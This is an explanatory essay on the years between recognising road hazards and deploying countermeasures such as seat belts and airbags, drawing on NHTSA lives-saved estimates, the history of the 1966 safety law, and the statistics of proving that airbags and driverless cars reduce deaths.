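# The delay between recognizing a hazard and deploying a countermeasure

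## The five stages between a hazard and a working countermeasure

A hazard is anything that can injure or kill people, such as a rigid steering column or a door that springs open in a crash. A countermeasure is a device, rule or practice that reduces the harm from a known hazard. Years usually separate the two, and sometimes decades. Crash researchers knew in the 1950s that collisions killed people by throwing them against the inside of the car or out of it, yet most Americans still did not wear seat belts thirty years later. Traffic still killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Most cases with usable dates and numbers come from the United States, which has the fullest records of such delays.

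The delay breaks down into five stages:

1. Recognition: people who could act come to see a harm as a preventable hazard with a particular cause.
2. Evidence: data show how large the hazard is and whether a proposed countermeasure works.
3. Remedy: engineers design and test the countermeasure and make it producible.
4. Mandate: a law, regulation or binding commitment requires it.
5. Uptake: the countermeasure reaches the people or machines at risk, and people use it correctly.

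The five stages form a safety learning loop, because a countermeasure in use produces new harm data that start the sequence again. We separate the stages because each stalls for its own reasons. A lawsuit can delay a mandate for years without affecting uptake, which depends on how long people keep their old cars and whether they wear seat belts.

A few American organisations appear often in these histories. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the safety standards that new cars and light trucks must meet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, airlines and pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, says it has run its own crash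 tests since 1995 to encourage designs that go beyond the federal standards. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), uses insurance claims to identify which vehicles and devices reduce losses.

### Starting the clock on the airbag

The airbag is a convenient example because its dates are well documented. John Hetrick filed the first patent application for a car airbag on 5 August 1952. In 1969 federal regulators gave notice that they might require airbags. After two decades of political and legal fighting, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring them in every new car built after 1 September 1997 and every new light truck built after 1 September 1998.

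So how long did the airbag take? It depends on which event starts the clock.

| Starting event | Year | Years until all new cars and light trucks had airbags (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | 1952 | 46 |
| First federal law on vehicle safety | 1966 | 32 |
| Federal notice | 1969 | 29 |
| Law requiring airbags | 1991 | 7 |

None of these answers is wrong, but they measure different things. The 46-year figure counts from 1952, when the airbag was only an idea on paper. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history of the airbag by an insurance executive who spent eighteen years on the IIHS board, dates the crucial steps towards a working device to the years after the 1966 law. Counting from 1952 therefore attributes to regulators years in which there was no airbag they could have required. Counting from 1969 measures only how long the government took once it had taken an interest,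 and leaves out any earlier delay.

Even the patent date is a less certain starting point than it seems. Albaum notes a sketch of an aircraft airbag by Assen Jordanoff, dated March 1952, five months before Hetrick's application. Five months hardly matter here, but "first" generally means the earliest document found so far.

The end date also depends on what counts as deployment, because a rule for new vehicles does nothing for the old ones still on the road. Kahane (2015), in the NHTSA review *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, found frontal airbags in 95 percent of cars and 91 percent of light trucks on the road in 2012. If deployment means that nearly everybody has the protection, airbags took about 60 years from the patent application. Comparing the delays for two countermeasures means little unless both are measured between the same kinds of events.

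### Stages overlap and repeat

The numbered list above suggests a relay race, with each stage waiting for the one before. Real histories are messier.

The airbags of the early 1990s could injure or kill infants and children in the front seat. In March 1997, six months before the airbag requirement applied to all new cars, NHTSA relaxed part of its crash test so that manufacturers could fit bags that inflate less forcefully. The evidence and remedy stages had started again while the first mandate was still taking effect. "Advanced" airbags, which either stay folded or inflate gently when a small child is in the seat, arrived between 2003 and 2006.

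Lap belts went through the stages in a different order. About half the states had passed laws requiring them by 1964, and by Kahane's figures, 99.7 percent of new cars in the 1965 model year had them in the front outer seats. The federal standard requiring them took effect on 1 January 1968.

Regulators sometimes require a countermeasure for years before evidence shows that it doesn't work. One of the first federal standards required locks on the folding front seats of two-door cars, to stop the seat backs from pitching forward in a crash. NHTSA evaluated the locks in 1987, nearly twenty years after the requirement began. It compared injury and death rates in two-door cars before and after the change, using four-door cars as a control group, and ran 28 simulated crashes with dummies. The locks made no measurable difference. In every test at 26.5 miles per hour, the weight of an unbelted dummy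 in the back seat either broke the lock or tore the whole front seat out of its track.

The lengths of the five stages therefore need not add up to the length of the loop. Adding them counts overlapping years twice, and a stage that happens more than once has no single length.

### How much protection a countermeasure gives

Dates alone say little about how many people a countermeasure protects in the meantime. For that, four quantities matter, and they multiply:

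protection at a given time = share fitted × share used × share used correctly × effectiveness when used

Protection here means the percentage by which the device reduces deaths among everyone exposed to the hazard. The share fitted, or fitment, is the proportion of vehicles that carry the device, whether or not anyone uses it. Effectiveness is the fall in deaths among people who use it.

Take seat belts in American cars in the early 1980s. Nearly all cars had them, so the first term is close to 1. Belt use stood below 15 percent in 1983, according to Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (the initials stand for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards). Call it one occupant in seven. NHTSA put the reduction in deaths among belted front-seat occupants at 40 to 50 percent, so 45 percent is a fair middle value. The third term can stay at 1,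 because NHTSA's estimates came largely from real crashes and already include people who wore their belts badly. The sum is then:

1 × 1/7 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.064

Seat belts were preventing about 6 percent of front-seat deaths, when they could have prevented 45 percent if everyone had worn them. A better-engineered belt would have done little to close that gap. With 86 percent of people wearing belts, the rate in 2012, the same belt in the same car prevents 39 percent.

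If anything, 6 percent is too high, because people who wear seat belts also tend to drive more carefully and so probably made up less than a seventh of the people in the worst crashes. The formula assumes that its four terms are independent, which is rarely completely true.

The formula also treats incorrect use as no use, which can understate the benefit. In an evaluation of child seats, NHTSA found that a correctly used seat cut the risk of death by 71 percent, but that parents used only 39 percent of seats correctly in 1984. The formula gives 0.39 × 0.71, or 28 percent, as the average benefit for children in seats. NHTSA put the actual average at 46 percent, which implies that misused seats still cut the risk by about 30 percent. For both belts and child seats, the first thing to check is whether effectiveness was measured among careful users or ordinary ones.

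The other terms can also be the weak one. Every new car sold in 2012 had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but only 20 percent of the cars on the road had it. The seat-back locks were widely fitted but had roughly zero effectiveness. An airbag is a passive restraint, meaning it works without any action by the occupant, and much of its appeal to regulators was that the second term no longer depended on what occupants did.

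### NHTSA's count of lives saved

The formula gives a percentage. Converting that to a number of people requires a model, and the standard model for American vehicles is the one used in Kahane's 2015 review.

The model starts from evaluations of individual devices. NHTSA compares deaths in vehicles built just before a vehicle model received a device with deaths in those built just after, and calculates the percentage reduction. The model then applies these percentages one after another. Suppose 1,000 drivers would die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy in a crash reduce these deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Three-point belts, if everyone wears them, reduce the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510. Frontal airbags reduce those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Together, the three devices save 619 people.

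In practice the model works backwards, because only actual deaths can be counted. It starts with the deaths in the federal census of fatal crashes, which began in 1975, and removes the devices one at a time, newest first. If *N* people died despite a device with effectiveness *E*, the device must have saved about *N* × *E* / (1 − *E*) others. For the 381 drivers who died despite their airbags, that gives 381 × 0.253 / 0.747, or 129 saved.

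Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012. The estimated total from 1960 through 2012 is 613,501 lives, more than half of them saved by seat belts.

Nobody can identify the people saved. Kahane, in the conference version of *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, calls the step to the total "a leap of faith" and describes the total as a hypothetical estimate. Without safer cars, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the 613,501 anyway. The split between devices is less certain than the total, because removing them in a different order would change how many lives are credited to each. The model also leaves out any technology that NHTSA has not yet evaluated, which lowers the total. The 2004 edition omitted stability control, which was already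 on sale, because the cars that had it had not yet crashed often enough to yield statistics.

The model is useful for studying delay because a device's effectiveness barely changes from year to year. NHTSA has rechecked seat belts, frontal airbags and stability control and found their effects quite stable. Differences between years therefore come mostly from how many people had the device and used it, and from how much they drove. This makes it possible to estimate what a given year would have looked like with a later year's uptake.

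Belt laws are the clearest case. Lives saved stayed between 4,000 and 4,600 a year from 1978 to 1983, then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, as states began to require people to wear the belts already in their cars. As a share of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among occupants of cars and light trucks, lives saved rose from 13.6 to 24.7 percent. Applying the 1988 share to 1984's 34,935 potential deaths gives about 8,600 lives saved, compared with the model's estimate of about 4,800. Each year of delay therefore meant up to 3,900 more deaths. If the pace of the preceding five years had continued, newer cars would have prevented about 650 of these without any law, which leaves some 3,200 for each year of delay. This estimate is less speculative than the grand total because it only moves a known change by a few years, while the total depends on imagining half a century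 without seat belts.

Simons and colleagues extended the count to 2019 and estimate that the technologies saved 40,099 lives that year. Their total for 1968 to 2019 exceeds 860,000. They attribute 552,174 of these to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. The agency's own press release, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000. The smaller number is the better estimate of what the mandates achieved, though it too depends on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without them.

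### Famous cases are slow cases

Airbags and seat belts have long written histories because disputes over them led to court rulings, hearings and books, while a device that went into every car without dispute is recorded only as a line in a table.

Energy-absorbing steering columns are one such device. Kahane's tables show that no new cars had them in the 1966 model year, 63 percent had them in 1967, and all had them in 1968. By 2012 they had saved an estimated 79,989 lives, nearly twice as many as frontal airbags (42,856). Dual master cylinders, which keep some braking power if one hydraulic circuit fails, went from 7 percent of new cars in 1965 to 100 percent in 1967.

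These quick cases may also look faster than they were. The tables record only how fast the device spread through new cars, and the earlier stages may have been long. Many cars built before the first federal standards also stayed on the road until the mid-1970s, so many drivers still lacked the new steering column after every new car had it. But the column went from no new cars to all of them in two years, much faster than the airbag, and an average of the well-known examples would miss such quick cases.

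The well-known examples also leave out the opposite extreme, hazards that still have no countermeasure. Tables of delays omit these cases because no one can measure the full delay until a countermeasure arrives.

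## Recognition: from blaming drivers to redesigning cars

Until the 1960s, most people who worked on road safety in the United States thought drivers caused crashes and the car had little to do with them. Albaum describes a network of traffic police, driving teachers and private associations, led by the National Safety Council, which ran safe-driving campaigns and compiled the country's crash statistics. Its members wanted better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful drivers, and assumed that manufacturers already built cars as safely as they could. *Are You As Safe As Your Car?*, an undated newspaper column from New York University's Center for Safety Education, gave the usual figure, that drivers and pedestrians caused nine-tenths of all accidents.

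In 1959 the Bureau of Public Roads, then the federal highway agency, told Congress that the figure was "of doubtful validity" for any broad study of the problem, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024). The Bureau noted that people seldom blamed the vehicle, partly because the crash had destroyed the evidence. The Commerce Department later gave two more reasons, that police wrote up crashes as traffic violations and that the aim of liability law was to find a person at fault.

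Even if drivers really do start nine crashes in ten, changing drivers may still be a poor way to save lives. What starts a crash can be different from what injures people in it, and the second may be much easier to change. Most of the dispute was about this point, which a presidential conference had more or less made in 1936, thirty years before Congress acted on it.

### Who gained from blaming drivers

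Campaigners summed up their programme as the "three E's" of enforcement, education and engineering. Ralph Nader, a lawyer whose 1965 book did much to discredit the programme, observed that the first two were aimed at the motorist and the third at the highway, so none of them addressed the car.

Car makers paid for a good deal of this work. Four of their executives founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937, and Time's *Safety Dividend*, an article from late 1938, put its grants so far at $1.25 million, spread over some sixteen groups. President Eisenhower set up a President's Committee for Traffic Safety in 1954. The two men who ran it worked in government offices and gave orders to civil servants, but by Nader's account most of their pay came from the Foundation and the IIHS. (The IIHS did no crash tests in those days. It gave grants to state traffic-safety programmes. Its later president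 was William Haddon, one of the driver theory's chief critics.)

General Motors (GM), the largest manufacturer, held this view most firmly. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, found that the company equated safety with preventing accidents, which it saw as a job for driving teachers, police and road builders. It also feared that talk of crashes would make driving look less fun. GM researcher Kenneth Stonex cleared every fixed object within 100 feet of the pavement at the company's test track and urged the same for public roads. This was good advice, but Nader pointed out that it needed only three or four engineers and that taxpayers would pay for the roads. In 1961 GM's president, John Gordon, told a safety congress that giving up on teaching drivers and making collisions harmless instead was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking".

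Money doesn't fully explain why people blamed drivers, since police officers and teachers did so too and had no cars to sell. Abraham Ribicoff, who later chaired the Senate hearings that finally pressed car makers on safety, first became known for his campaign against speeding as governor of Connecticut. Others accepted the deaths. In *Comments on automobile traffic*, written for the research institute RAND, Williams (1958) argued that such a large traffic system was bound to kill a substantial number of people, and that the death rate at the time was not alarming given how much value people got from cars.

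### The second collision

The idea of redesigning cars came largely from doctors, who saw the injuries. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon, treated people whose faces had struck car interiors. In the 1930s he put seat belts in his own car, designed a padded dashboard and got Walter Chrysler's attention. The 1937 Dodge had handles and knobs less likely to injure people, and the 1939 Studebaker had similar features, but the big manufacturers forgot about interior safety during the Second World War. In 1936 President Roosevelt had appointed the Accident Prevention Conference, which concluded that engineering protected drivers from their own folly better than law enforcement did. The conference asked manufacturers to change their cars voluntarily, but the big manufacturers ignored it.

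Hugh DeHaven had survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War, and he wanted to know why he had lived when others died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. The physics of such falls is similar to that of car crashes. If a person falls from height *h* and comes to rest over a distance *d*, the average deceleration is roughly *h*/*d* times gravity. A 50-foot fall ends at about 39 miles per hour. Stopping within three inches means 200 times gravity, and stopping within a foot means 50. The same calculation applies to a driver thrown against a dashboard, so a few inches of yielding metal can save the driver's life. How widely the force spreads over the body matters too. DeHaven concluded that people could briefly withstand 200 times gravity if the force acted across the body rather than along it.

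His paper led to a crash-injury project at Cornell Medical School, first on aircraft and then on cars. Elmer Paul, a sergeant in the Indiana State Police, had already begun recording how people died in survivable crashes. Cornell extended this to injuries of every kind. For sixty days, patrol officers and doctors in selected counties of three states filled in long forms on the damage to cars and injuries to people. The results appeared in December 1954. About 20 percent of the casualties had been hurt because they were thrown out of the car, and being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many motorists had believed that being "thrown clear" would save them.

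Manufacturers responded by fitting stronger door latches. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, was not convinced. He told a reporter that perhaps people were opening the doors themselves to get out as fast as they could.

John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, tested animals and human subjects to find how much deceleration a body could take. Air Force experiments with rocket sleds showed that a person in a proper belt and harness could withstand a force of 4,870 pounds without injury. The Air Force was also interested in cars, because car crashes hospitalized more of its people than anything else did.

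William Haddon, a physician at the New York State Health Department, turned these findings into a theory. He took its core idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that only an exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical, can injure a living body. In a crash the energy is mechanical, and it reaches people through the car much as typhoid reaches them through water. Engineers can slow that energy down, spread it out or keep it away from people, whoever started the crash. In 1962 Haddon and a colleague, James Goddard, called the occupant's impact with the vehicle the second collision and said it was more important than the first. They also argued from experience with disease that measures work much better when they don't need the public's continued cooperation.

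One objection was that crashes were too rare to design for. Haddon replied, in a late-1960s address reissued as *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (2021), that at least one car in five would eventually be in a crash that injured someone inside it, whereas fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the polio virus before vaccines fell ill with polio. He based his estimate on a federal health survey that counted more than four million people injured a year. The National Safety Council counted far fewer (1.4 million in 1957, against nearly five million in Public Health Service figures), at least partly because it defined injury differently. Using the Council's count would lower the one-in-five figure considerably, but crashes would still be routine over a car's lifetime.

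### Haddon's matrix

In the same address Haddon divided the problem into phases before, during and after the crash. He later combined these phases with factors relating to the person, the vehicle and the environment in a grid. This grid, the Haddon matrix, is still the standard framework in injury-prevention textbooks. The example below condenses one from *A life course approach to injury prevention* (Hosking, Ameratunga and colleagues, 2011).

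| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Driving skill, speeding | Brakes, roadworthiness, visibility | Speed limits, graduated licences |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Seat belts, airbags | Median barriers, seat-belt laws |
| After the crash | First-aid knowledge, existing illness | Easy access for rescuers, no explosion | Emergency services, rehabilitation |

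An analyst uses the matrix by taking one kind of death and looking in each of the nine cells for something that could have prevented it. For example, a drunk driver might leave the road at night, hit a tree and bleed to death before an ambulance arrives. The top row includes keeping him from driving drunk. The middle row includes a seat belt, a steering column that collapses on impact, and no tree so close to the road. The bottom row includes a faster ambulance with a trained crew. Any one of these might have saved him, even though a police report would list only drink as the cause.

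The three E's fell almost entirely in the top row, and mostly in its first and last cells. The vehicle's part in the crash itself got very little attention, and the bottom row got even less. Haddon cited a survey in which fewer than 60 percent of 133 cities and towns specified what first-aid equipment an ambulance had to carry.

The grid gives no basis for ranking its cells, since it doesn't show what each measure costs or how many people it would save. It also came too late to influence the 1966 legislation, which was based on the simpler idea of the second collision.

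### From an argument to a law

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an aide to the governor of New York, had met Haddon through state health work. His article "Epidemic on the Highways" appeared in *The Reporter* magazine in April 1959. He wrote that asking individuals to drive carefully was like fighting typhoid by urging each family to boil its own water. He also mocked the National Safety Council's holiday forecasts, noting that the 390 deaths it predicted for one New Year's weekend would have been ten percent fewer than on ordinary days. His main argument was about control, since some eighty million people drove cars but perhaps a dozen decided how to build them.

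Moynihan later joined the Labor Department, where he hired Nader as a consultant in 1964. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on 30 November 1965. It began with the Chevrolet Corvair, a GM car whose rear end could break away in a turn, then attacked the whole safety establishment.

Congress had been moving slowly for years. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began holding hearings in 1956, but Congress didn't pass a law until 1964. It set safety requirements for cars the government bought. Roberts lost his seat that autumn. Annual traffic deaths rose from about 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Ribicoff opened his Senate hearings in March 1965, and in July television viewers watched GM's chairman and president struggle to tell Senator Robert Kennedy what the company spent on safety research. They first said $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. GM later insisted the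 figure was $193 million.

Then it emerged that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They looked for evidence that he had a financial stake in lawsuits over the Corvair, and asked about his personal life, his politics and his attitude to Jews. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to him in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee. In April 1966 the manufacturers' association dropped its opposition to federal standards.

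The scandal probably did more to speed up and strengthen the law than to bring it about. President Johnson had proposed a bill on 2 March, and two leading senators had already said they would toughen it. His version would have made the government wait two years and find existing standards inadequate before it could write its own. The final law required the government to issue standards. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966.

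The Act required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable and objective, and had to specify how a vehicle should perform rather than how to build it. Manufacturers had to notify buyers of safety defects, and federal standards overrode inconsistent state ones. The only floor dispute was over criminal penalties, which both houses rejected. The Act did not require regulators to prefer devices that work automatically, although Haddon and Nader both wanted that. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, dealt with drivers and roads through state programmes, and a state without an approved programme could lose 10 percent of its federal highway aid.

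### What the driver's side got right

The death rate fell from 11.4 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962, before any federal standard for cars. Nader called this progress an illusion, because deaths per 100,000 people had barely changed, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Both sets of figures are right. Each mile became safer, but Americans drove much more, so their risk in a given year stayed about the same.

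Crash protection cannot have contributed much to the recent improvement in road safety, since it was still saving very few people in 1960. Moynihan thought that doctors had become better at keeping victims alive. The Bureau of Public Roads found that most of the improvement had come in towns, chiefly because fewer pedestrians died. It also found that roads with fully controlled access, such as the new interstates, had a third to a half of the usual accident and death rates.

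The evidence for measures aimed at drivers is mixed. The Bureau judged that taking licences away from repeat offenders under a points system reduced accidents, though it had reservations about the studies. It found little relation between the standard driving test and safety, and no sound evidence for driver education. Reducing drink-driving had far more potential. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* reported that between half and three-quarters of drivers who died in crashes they had apparently started had been drinking, usually heavily. That proportion indicates how much an effective drink-driving law might prevent, but not how much any particular law did. The best proof that enforcement can save lives came later, from the belt-wearing laws of the 1980s.

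Haddon never disputed this. Heavy drinking was the first factor he discussed under the pre-crash phase, and the early federal standards for state programmes covered drink-driving tests. But advocates of redesign overstated its benefits. In the late 1960s Haddon quoted preliminary estimates that energy-absorbing steering assemblies were cutting driver deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 percent, whereas Kahane later found a 12 percent reduction in driver deaths in head-on collisions. C. Hunter Shelden, a doctor whom Moynihan quoted, thought that safer interiors would prevent 75 percent of deaths, about three times the share that all vehicle safety technology together prevented in 1988.

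### Why the facts were not enough

By 1955 the main facts were in print, and both the American Medical Association and the American College of Surgeons had called for safer cars, but doctors could not redesign them. Moynihan pointed out that the dozen or so people who could were easier to reach than eighty million drivers. However, a few of those people were also enough to block a change.

Some people in the industry had understood early. Alex Haynes, Ford's safety engineer, began crash-injury research in 1951, and in 1955 Ford compared 81 crashed cars with seat belts to 81 similar ones without them. Belts cut injuries by about 60 percent. Ford then built its 1956 advertising around safety, and one in seven buyers ordered belts, far more than the company had planned for. But Chevrolet, GM's main brand, outsold Ford that year, as it had in other years, and Ford dropped the campaign. For the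 next decade, the industry's standard answer was that "safety doesn't sell," based on this one ambiguous sales result.

The question people asked also mattered. In 1955 a manufacturers' committee under Gandelot concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving". That is literally true, since a belt mainly protects people once safe driving has failed. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the committee never published it. Motorists made a similar mistake. Most thought they drove better than average, so they took campaigns against bad drivers to be about other people, and few demanded safer cars for themselves.

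Neither group learned of its mistake from the crash records. The Commerce Department cited a Bureau of Public Roads analysis that found almost entirely different drivers crashed each year, so removing repeat offenders would hardly change the next year's total. Finding this took a deliberate search, just as Cornell had to design its own forms to learn about ejection. As long as police recorded violations but not how door latches performed, another twenty years of ordinary reports would still have led people to blame drivers.

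## Evidence and remedy: proving that a device works and finding where it harms

General Motors began selling cars with airbags around January 1974, but the first sound estimate of how many deaths airbags prevent came out in October 1991. Fights over regulation explain much of that gap, and the rarity of fatal crashes explains a good part of the rest. A small fleet has too few deaths for anyone to tell an effective device from a useless one.

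### Two deaths a year

In 1973 GM said it would sell 50,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year and 100,000 in the next. NHTSA designed its evaluation around those numbers, but by May 1974 it expected at most 8,000 of the cars to be on the road by the end of the year (Mela 1974, *NHTSA's Evaluation of Air Cushion Restraint System Effectiveness (ACRS)*). Albaum puts the final total at 10,243.

NHTSA had estimated from past crashes of similar cars that 22 people would die in the front seats of the planned fleet over 20 months if airbags did nothing. The fleet would spend about 1.27 million car-months on the road, so the expected rate was about two deaths a year for every 10,000 cars. An airbag that prevented 30 percent of these deaths would cut the rate to 1.4.

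Over five years, the cars GM sold should have had about ten deaths without working airbags and seven with them. But a fleet that averages ten deaths in five years will have seven or fewer about 22 percent of the time by chance, so seven deaths would have been weak evidence that the airbags worked.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, give a formula for how large a trial has to be. Suppose a device cuts deaths by a fraction *A*, and we want an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Their formula then reduces to a simple rule for how many deaths the fleet should expect without the device:

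expected deaths = 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / *A*²

Detecting a 30 percent reduction in deaths would have required 48 deaths. At two deaths a year, GM's fleet would have taken 24 years to reach that number, while the 150,000 cars in the original plan would have taken about a year and a half. If the airbag had been half as effective, GM's fleet would have needed more than a century.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on knowing how many people would have died without airbags. NHTSA didn't know this, because nobody knew what sort of person bought a car with airbags. Mela records that some people expected very safety-conscious buyers, while others expected reckless drivers trying to avoid the ignition interlock, which stopped other 1974 cars from starting until people in front fastened their belts. NHTSA therefore planned to compare people in crashes of similar severity, judged from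 photographs of the damaged cars. Because there were so few airbag cars, its fallback was to match each person in one with about 20 similar people in other cars, which could show whether airbags helped but not how much.

By April 1976 the airbags had inflated in 89 crashes, in which four people died. Mela's planning figures implied at most one or two deaths in that many crashes, even if airbags gave no protection. Kahane, then a young analyst at NHTSA, calculated that four deaths were too many to be consistent with the agency's claim that airbags were 55 percent effective. But one of the four was a baby who had been lying unrestrained on the front seat and was injured by panic braking, and in two other cases the crash had destroyed the passenger compartment. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA, called the field data the "Achilles heel" of his case for requiring airbags. A GM engineer reported in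 *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) that the cars had covered over 400 million miles, still too few for statistically valid conclusions.

### No cars, no data

In May 1975, after 44 deployments, GM told NHTSA that there was too little evidence to justify replacing seat belts with airbags. It proposed to spend five more years gathering field experience, although it had no plans to sell airbags after the 1976 model year. Allied Chemical, which made airbags, said it would not produce them on any real scale without a federal requirement. Regulators therefore lacked the data to defend a mandate, and without one, manufacturers would not build enough cars with airbags to produce that data.

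George Eads, an official at the White House's Council on Wage and Price Stability, suggested that the government pay to put airbags in 500,000 cars a year. By the rule above, a single year's cars would have been enough to detect a 30 percent reduction in about six months of driving. Estimates of the cost ranged from $50 million to $150 million. Gregory was open to a test but refused to suspend his rulemaking while it ran. In December 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, chose a large demonstration over a mandate. He already believed that airbags worked, so his main aim was to persuade the public.

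Nothing on the necessary scale happened until the airbag rule of the 1980s put airbags into ordinary cars.

### Laboratory tests, insurance claims and death records

Laboratory tests can be run before anyone buys the device. GM inflated airbags in front of human volunteers at eight levels of severity and caused nothing worse than scrapes and bruises. It also set airbags off without warning while people were driving, and none of them lost control. Such tests show what happens to a particular body in a particular staged crash, but not how often real crashes are like that or how real passengers sit. NHTSA's estimates of lives saved relied heavily on test data and were therefore unstable. In August 1974 the agency estimated that airbags with lap belts would prevent 15,600 deaths a year once every car had them, and by December it had cut the estimate to 11,600.

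Insurance claims are the quickest way to measure a device's effect on real roads, because injuries are far more common than deaths. HLDI studied claims over $5,000 from frontal crashes of 1990-model cars between April and December 1990, and published the results in October 1991, less than a year after the last crash. Drivers with airbags were as likely to be injured as drivers with automatic belts, but their rate of moderate and severe injuries was 28 percent lower. Claims data are less useful for measuring deaths and for checking whether the same sort of people buy the cars being compared. The airbag cars tended to be larger and more expensive, so HLDI had to adjust for that.

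Measuring the effect on deaths requires national data, so IIHS used FARS, the federal census of fatal crashes, for a study that came out in the same month as HLDI's. It compared driver deaths in frontal crashes, where airbags should help, with driver deaths in all other crashes, where they should have no effect. Reckless buyers raise both numbers, so the ratio between them should stay about the same unless the airbag is working. This accounts for differences in who buys airbags, and it doesn't require knowing how far the cars travelled. IIHS found 28 percent fewer driver deaths in frontal crashes and 19 percent fewer in crashes of all kinds.

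That result required data on deaths from 1985 to 1991 and the assumption that airbags have no effect outside frontal crashes. With more data, IIHS could compare cars directly with earlier versions of the same models, and in 1993 it estimated 16 percent for all crashes. NHTSA's estimates early in 1994 were lower, at 8 or 12 percent depending on the method. By then there was little doubt that airbags saved drivers, but the size of the benefit was still uncertain by a factor of two.

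### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars raise the same problem, except that the new device is now the driver. Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars must travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as people. Let *R* be the chance of completing one mile without a death. The chance of completing *n* miles without one is then *R*ⁿ. For a confidence level *C*, *R*ⁿ must fall to 1 − *C*, so:

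*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

In 2013 Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new kind of car has a death rate no higher than that, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The cars must cover that distance without a death, where human drivers would have about three. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than people, with an 80 percent chance of success, takes 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. The equivalent test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without one, because human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

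The formula counts only distance as evidence. In a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini added that the inference holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Developers of self-driving software keep changing it, so the miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were on the road, which is the problem Gregory had with airbags.

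### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. They were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had 58, or 95 percent fewer.

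The Waymo data come from crash reports that NHTSA requires, and they include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human data come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates vary widely by location. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

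The comparison also has to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's record with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

This is a company's study of its own product, but there are good reasons to believe the general result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, sets out the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo posts the underlying data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covered about 50 million driverless miles and found a police-reportable crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The largest adjustment in Waymo's favour raises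 the human injury rate to include the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without it, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent.

Waymo has too few miles to test deaths separately, so coming close to 275 million miles doesn't settle whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The results cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. They also pool every software version, so they describe the average of past versions, not the current one. The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent.

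### The children whom airbags killed

A good average can also hide a group for whom a device makes things worse. This happened with airbags, and there had been warnings.

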